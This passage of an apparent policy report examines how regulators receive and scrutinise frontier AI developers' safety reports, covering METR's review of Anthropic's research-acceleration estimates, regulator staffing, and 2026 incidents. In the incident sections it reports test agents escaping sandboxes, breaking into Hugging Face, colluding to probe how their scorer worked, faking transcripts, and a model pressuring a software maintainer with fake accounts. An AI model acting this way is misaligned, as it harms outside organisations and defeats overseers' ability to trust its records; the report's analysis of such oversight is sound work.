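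METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

#### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

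The concern is fair because a report that helped competitors move faster could make the risks worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the full evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

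Readers therefore have to ask how independent METR was. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

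#### What Anthropic had said in August

In its public August report, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company also said it was less confident about this than before.

The private version of the report was more worrying, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

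METR still agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it objected that the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, so the public wording understated how close the company was. The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, just as 1,000 scenarios are too few to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3%.

Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true. A careful reader would have found nothing wrong with it, but could not have told from it whether the estimate was 1.3 or 1.97. The reasons for concern were the number, its uncertainty and the company's own doubts, most of which the summary left out. METR needed the private report to find the difference, and an official at Cal OES would have no right under SB 53 to ask for that report.

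### What reports are still good for

Some information is available only in reports. Testing public products would not have revealed the eleven-month classifier gap. The August report also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appears more powerful than the best Mythos model and that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

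Rough figures can also be enough to follow a trend. If a developer's tests always bring out about 80% of a model's ability, every score will be too low, but the direction will still be right. Within days of METR's publication, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised its forecasts of when AI could replace all of a company's human researchers. The most bullish forecaster had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All of the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They had only METR's published estimates, with the wide range of 1.3 to 3.

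A trend can still mislead if the reports leave out some models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Experts can sometimes work out things that a report doesn't state. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The estimate has three steps:

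1. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the gain from extra work follows a square-root rule, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
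3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the figure to perhaps 10 times.

In emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees had put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The match with Cotra's estimate is limited evidence, because the polls were informal and Cotra's second step depends on a very simple economic model. Still, it's a useful check that anyone could make from published numbers. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, inferred from a figure Anthropic had published that the company's individual researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

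Public statements also let outsiders hold a developer to its own rules. Under Anthropic's policy, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Because the published threshold includes a number, Cotra could compare it with METR's public findings, and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

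## Who in government can read the reports?

METR could find the weak points in Anthropic's reports partly because its staff had built and run similar tests. Governments employ few people with that experience. AISI in the UK probably employs the most, with more than 100 technical staff, but it has no legal right to receive anything from developers. The EU's AI Office receives the most detailed reports and has about 40 people in its unit for frontier models. CAISI, in the US, has about an eighth of AISI's budget.

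| | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140 (June 2026) | About 200 (June 2026) | – |
| Specialists | Over 40 in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (June 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (June 2026) | – |
| Budget | €46.5 million (autumn 2025) | £66 million a year (June 2026), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year (November 2026) |
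| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 (August 2026) | – |
| Leadership | New lead scientific adviser (August 2026) | Two directors (November 2026) | Acting director only (November 2026) |
| Its own tests | Legal power to test since August 2026 | Tests models before and after release | Tests models, but stopped publishing reports in 2026 |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes CAISSI as "tiny" but gives no headcount. The $10 million budget implies a rough upper limit of 40 people, assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, and nothing is spent on computing power.

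### How many people at the AI Office work on frontier models?

Published staff counts for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different groups. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The rest of the Office does other work, such as enforcing the rules on chatbots and deepfakes.

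In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. This is probably the same unit, counted on a different date or without some temporary staff.

The third figure is harder to reconcile with the other two. On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. If they had all joined the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 people by the autumn. But the New York Times still put the unit at about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The 38 may have gone to other units, or not started yet. It is also possible that the announcement presented the existing unit as a new team, since 38 is so close to the other two figures.

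The best estimate is therefore that about 40 people might read a Model Report. Fewer can judge the tests in it. Virkkunen said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Those staff are well suited to judging results on hacking, but the Code of Practice also covers biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation, which require different expertise.

The Office can get some of that expertise from outside. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began in August. The members advise the Office but are not on its staff, so it is unclear how many hours they could spend on confidential reports.

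The same announcement named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. His job includes supporting the Office's model testing.

The Office also uses outside evaluators, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the Office. Contractors can supply skills the Office lacks, such as experience handling dangerous pathogens. But someone in the Office still has to choose the right questions to ask them and judge their answers.

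### Why the AI Office hires slowly

In autumn 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160. The following June, Virkkunen put it at "more than 140", so the office probably either hired fewer people than planned or lost staff almost as fast as it hired them.

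Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. The Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. That pay compares well with a university salary, but technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The EU's rigid pay scales leave the Office little room to offer more to a candidate it particularly wants.

Staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out most British and American experts. The EU institutions are under political pressure to hire from all 27 member states, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required it. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, told Transformer that there were very few European AI experts to begin with. Many move to the US for higher pay or prefer a city with more AI companies than Brussels.

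Recruitment then takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Senior posts were also slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the job of running the safety unit were still vacant the following autumn.

The Office has still hired some well-qualified people. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Others joined from Google and AISI. But at least two of the Office's staff left for AISI in 2025.

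Politicians and think tanks have asked for a much bigger team. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in late 2024 that the compliance and safety units together needed at least 200 people. In May 2026, Voss and four colleagues from other political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item. They presumably meant 160 people working on frontier models, because the whole Office already had almost that many staff.

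### How AISI hired faster

In August 2025, AISI had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. By June 2026 it had about 200, more than 100 of them technical, according to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Director AISI*. These approximate figures suggest that AISI became smaller but more technical. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in May, probably counting only technical staff.

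AISI got permission to bypass some of the normal hiring rules. British civil service jobs usually require open competition, but the law allows exceptions. In 2024, AISI told the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission then tried out "Class Approvals", described in its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). These let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition if it kept to agreed types of role and put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, expanded the scheme, and later offered it to other parts of government.

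Hiring without open competition makes it easier to recruit from a small circle of people who already know each other. AI safety is a small field, and many of its researchers have worked for the companies whose models AISI tests. The regulator tries to limit the risk by publishing the more senior exceptions to open competition.

AISI also pays technical staff more than the civil service pay scale allows, by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary government salary. At the top grade in AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, for a total of £145,000 (about $195,000). AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* offered the most senior researcher £230,000 to £240,000, while the director, an equal co-leader, would get at most £162,500.

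AISI can consider technical candidates of almost any nationality. Some roles still require security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years. This is an obstacle for someone moving from San Francisco, but it is less restrictive than the EU's citizenship rule.

AISI still can't match industry pay. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers, and some described their time there as a government "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. The phrase suggests they expect to leave. AISI asks its chief research officer to stay for at least a year, compared with three years for the director.

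AISI's leadership changed several times in 2026. In May, Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. In September, Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

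AISI does not seem to have lost political support over the changes. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Who directs CAISSI?

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been its acting director.

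In practice, the White House has played a growing role. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISSI. By October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

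A White House official justified the move by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This argument has some merit, because CAISSI helps run the federal framework for testing models before release, and several decisions that might follow from a bad result would involve the White House anyway. Supporters also think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money.

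Critics worry that the White House could change or play down findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Staff who know which answer their superiors want may also choose easier tests or describe an ambiguous result more gently.

This concern is much harder to dismiss now that CAISSI has stopped publishing reports, because outsiders can't compare the unit's findings with what the White House says and does. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the unit more money and support, so even a company that CAISSI tests thought it was too weak.

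### The state offices may need only one good reader

The state agencies have experience handling emergencies or supervising financial companies, but until recently they had little reason to employ anyone who could interpret an AI evaluation. Cal OES has hired at least one person from the field, a co-writer of Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*. Developers will fund New York's office, so it should be able to pay for specialists if the state's hiring rules allow.

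Governments would not need many people to read the reports. If eight large developers each sent Cal OES four 20-page summaries of internal-use risk a year, the total would be 640 pages. At ten pages an hour, one careful reader would finish in 64 hours, or about eight working days.

A state therefore needs one or two people who can recognise when a summary leaves out something important and who are senior enough to call the developer and ask about it. A generalist could read all 640 pages and not notice that a company had tested its model with the safeguards on. But relying on one person is risky, because the state could lose all its expertise if that person took a job with a developer.

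### How long would it take to read the EU's reports?

The AI Office has much more to read. The Commission has not published how many Model Reports it receives or how long they are, so the estimate below is based on assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that send Model Reports | 10 | |
| Reports from each developer a year, including major updates | 4 | 40 reports |
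| Length of a report | 250 pages | 10,000 pages |
| Careful reading speed | 10 pages an hour | 1,000 hours per reader |
| Readers for each report, one for each risk in the Code | 4 | 4,000 hours |
| Time a specialist has for reading | 800 hours a year | 5 specialists |

The first figure is well below the number of signatories because some have probably not trained a model large enough to qualify. The length is a guess based on Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which has more than 200 pages. A Model Report could be longer because it includes samples of the model's answers, or much shorter if the company writes concisely. The 800 hours are about half a working year, which leaves time for meetings, training and other duties.

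On these assumptions, five specialists could read all the reports. If they spent the same amount of time again writing questions and discussing the answers with developers, the Office would need ten specialists, about a quarter of the safety unit. If reports were also twice as frequent and twice as long, it would need 40, the entire unit.

Checking the results would take far longer. Suppose each report covers 30 evaluations, and an official spends ten minutes on each of the 300 or so transcripts needed to catch a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time:

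- 30 evaluations with 300 transcripts each make 9,000 transcripts per report;
- at ten minutes each, these take 1,500 hours;
- 40 reports take 60,000 hours a year, or the reading time of 75 specialists.

That is nearly twice the size of the unit, and ten minutes is optimistic when some transcripts run to dozens of pages. The Office could instead check only the five most important evaluations in each report, which would take 10,000 hours, or between 12 and 13 specialists. This is feasible, but only if the Office has people who can identify those five.

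AI tools could greatly reduce the hours this work takes, as CAISI found when it searched its own logs for cheating. But the best models for it come from the developers whose reports the Office is checking. An official would want to test such a tool on transcripts with known problems before relying on it.

The workload will also be uneven, because companies often release models within days of each other. If three reports arrived in one week, a biology specialist would need 75 hours, or about two working weeks, to read them, and the public could already be using all three models by then.

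### Would more staff solve the problem?

More staff would clearly help the AI Office check results, but METR's study of Anthropic shows that a small team can do a lot with good access. The study took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, so at that rate six or seven people could study ten developers in a year. They would cover only one risk, the automation of AI research, so the Office would need several such teams to cover every risk.

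A large team can't do much without access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days. During that time its technical staff could still study older models, but they couldn't do the work AISI is best known for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, and suggest that it also put more effort into research and helping British testing companies grow.

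The AI Office had a similar problem. The Next Web reported that, before the Office's powers took effect, it and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office can now demand access, but it needs a reason beyond curiosity about the model.

Access also varies in depth. According to The New York Times, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) do not receive information about how developers train their best models. On its website, AISI describes "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be true if some developers share much more than others, or if AISI learns about developers' safety methods but not about training.

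Computing power matters more for agencies that run tests than for those that only read reports. Hiring ten more engineers would do little for an agency that could not pay to run its best tests. In July 2026, AISI warned that cheap tests could underestimate how good a model is at hacking, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). AISI can run more of these tests because it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. CAISSI has $10 million for salaries and all other costs, including computing power unless another agency or the developer provides it.

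Competition from industry is probably the hardest constraint to remove, because higher pay only partly solves it. Agencies need people who know how developers work, and many of those people have worked for a developer or might want to later. Strict conflict-of-interest rules protect an agency's independence but make its jobs less attractive. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company might well choose to keep them, and a government that allowed this would have someone with a financial interest in the results reading the reports.

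## What were governments told when AI agents under test attacked outside organisations?

In July 2026, agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other companies during tests. A Claude model that AISI was testing also acted against a real software project.

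The European Commission heard about the first two cases before the public did, according to its officials. California's agency concluded that the state's law did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would show their full ability. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents started looking for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems, where they downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models.

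Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test. They decide that it can continue. |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline. |
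| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system of unknown origin has attacked it. It has already told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved, and tells Hugging Face. |
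| 20–21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission, going by what Commission officials said later. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public in a blog post. |

OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and about eight weeks after agents had reached the internet in training. It told the victim the same day and the public the next day. The reporting laws' deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so they do little to speed up detection.

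It is also hard to say when OpenAI as a company knew what the agents were doing. One team saw part of the behaviour in May, and on-call staff saw more in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Officials probably first heard of the attack when Hugging Face contacted a law enforcement agency, but Hugging Face could not yet tell them who the attacker was. It is unclear whether or when OpenAI told any US federal agency or the UK government.

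In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners.

### The Anthropic and AISI cases

Fewer dates are clear for the other two cases.

| | Anthropic's models and three companies | AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Unclear | July 2026 |
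| When the developer knew | Unclear | Unclear |
| When the victims learned of it | Unclear | Unclear |
| Which government knew | The European Commission, before the public did | The UK, because AISI ran the test |
| When the public learned of it | 30 July | By October |

In the AISI case, the government had the information first. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to the software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

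*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI questioned it separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model describes attacking a stranger as harmful, but an official would learn very little from this about how the model behaves. Anthropic's own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

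None of the reporting laws fits this case well. The model deceived a stranger, not its developer, so SB 53's clause on deception would not cover it. The incident caused no harm, so it was closer to a near miss under the EU's Code of Practice.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was far too much to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable.

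OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that would work on any task in the test. They were reluctant to rely on it because they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had reached the answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the cheat would have worked.

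METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first statement had said the agents wanted the test's solutions. The difference matters to a regulator. A company can address the theft of answers by storing them more securely, but agents that study how their overseers check their work, and attack another company to learn more, are a much more general problem.

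The agents also researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked steps. All the faking METR saw was small in scale, but it is a problem for any agency that plans to check results by reading transcripts.

OpenAI limited what the researchers could investigate. They could look only at events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to change. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, although METR said it had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

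METR seems to have challenged OpenAI where it could. It told OpenAI that the first sets of data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

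No one independent of OpenAI has therefore published a full check of what the company knew before 20 July, and the early dates in the timeline come largely from its own account.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

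Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. One said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public", as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and published its blog post on 21 July, so the Commission had about a day's notice at most. Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not tell members of the Parliament, who would then have learned of the attack from the blog post.

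Commentators disagree on whether the Act obliged OpenAI to report the attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption likely puts the attack outside the reporting duty. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe.

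The Alliance has the better argument. An internal research prototype did most of the hacking, but OpenAI's own report describes GPT-5.6 Sol running code on a Hugging Face server and copying some private data. Those actions alone would count as a break-in.

The exemption also does not cover testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a test that should have been sealed. The rule might apply because Hugging Face is a real company, but the legislators probably had planned trials in mind.

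Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this attack, but that future incidents may not be reportable. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the attack, even though the harm to Hugging Face might have been nearly the same.

If the duty applied, the Code of Practice gave OpenAI five days from 20 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the Commission well within that time, but it is unclear whether this first notice contained everything the Code requires or when a formal report followed. The AI Office later decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

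### Why California's law did not cover it

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The clause on loss of control comes closest to describing what happened. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the clause also requires death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt nobody. The attack also fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

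Cal OES's position is weaker under the clause on models that deceive their developer, which does not require an injury. METR found that agents faked parts of the transcripts OpenAI would use to see what the agents had done. The exception for tests of deception would not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking.

OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not the company's safety controls. The behaviour would also have to demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. But METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so Cal OES may have reached its view without the most relevant evidence.

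The deadlines would have differed a good deal if each law had applied.

| Rules | Did they cover the attack? | Deadline, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, because a released model took part | 25 July |
| California | No, according to Cal OES | 4 August |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not, because they copy California's definition | 23 July |

The narrow definition in SB 53 was a political choice. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill before it became law, and that its duty to report hacking now applied only when physical harm occurred.

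State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that the Hugging Face attack "would have been covered by SB 1047". Newsom's office replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

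Wiener is probably right that the state would have learned of the attack under a broader law. It's harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented it, because an auditor who visited once a year could easily have accepted OpenAI's view that the sandbox was secure.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

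### The incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI was slower to disclose two earlier incidents. In the spring, its agents spent two months on a dormant German-language wiki, making roughly 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. Researchers uncovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Its leaders had known for weeks by then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

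It is unclear what OpenAI told the EU about the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Regnier would not say when it had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Regnier might have meant the report on Hugging Face. The Commission could clear this up by publishing a list of the incidents reported to it, with dates.

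The other case involved RubyGems, an online library of software. On 11 September, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

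Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act is vague enough to allow this, and a company that isn't sure what its agents did can say it has nothing serious to report yet. Regnier has warned developers that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the public learned of both cases because outsiders investigated, not through mandatory reporting.

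### Had earlier test reports given a warning?

Earlier tests had shown that models could carry out attacks like this and that they sometimes cheated. AISI had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complicated hacking operations. OpenAI cited this result when it first disclosed the attack. CAISI had caught models cheating on its hacking tests.

METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat, according to The Decoder.

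An official who considered these findings together might have asked developers how securely they isolated their hacking tests. But the connection is easier to see in hindsight, and one agent looking up an answer is very different from 700 agents attacking a company together.

System cards were unlikely to contain a warning about OpenAI's prototype, because the company never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol was a released model, but the tested version had reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the protections in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, a system card could have accurately described the public version as safe while revealing little about the risk inside the company.

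Government reviews before release have the same gap. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so officials were already paying attention to that model. They had no similar reason to look at a prototype with no release date. Among routine reports, SB 53's confidential summaries of internal-use risk were the most likely to cover the prototype, but it is not public whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned it.

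The most specific warnings were in OpenAI's own records from May and June. If the company had told the AI Office in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, the Office would have had about six weeks to ask questions before the break-in. But the Code set no deadline for reporting a near miss, and OpenAI's incident leaders had not yet understood what the agents were doing.

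## Have reported results changed any government decision?

Governments made several important decisions about frontier models in 2026, but it is hard to trace any of the public ones to a test result that a developer had to report. Most followed attacks by AI agents, which the public learned about from companies or outside researchers. President Trump's executive order on testing new models was instead probably influenced heavily by Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but no federal law required Anthropic to disclose those results.

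Test results have changed AI models more clearly than they have changed government decisions. Government testers in the UK and the US have found weaknesses that developers then fixed, and developers have held back models because of their own test results.

### The EU's first formal requests

News reports seem to give different dates for the AI Office's first use of its power to demand information. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives the date as Monday 24 August. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies.

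Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. She said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The letters therefore went out in the week of 24 August, and the Commission gave its figure for the number of companies a week later.

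That figure can mislead because the requests covered two subjects. The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, and far fewer companies have trained such models. The Commission did not name any recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none replied immediately.

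As Virkkunen described them, the safety questions covered three topics:

- **Security:** how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. In October she added that the Office had asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- **Outside evaluators:** how much access developers give them, and what happens to safety recommendations from outside the company.
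- **Monitoring:** how developers watch what people do with a model after its release.

These questions are mostly about how a company works. The answers could help an official judge a test result, for example by showing that an outside evaluator had seen only the public version of a model. But nothing in Virkkunen's description suggests that a particular result had worried the Office.

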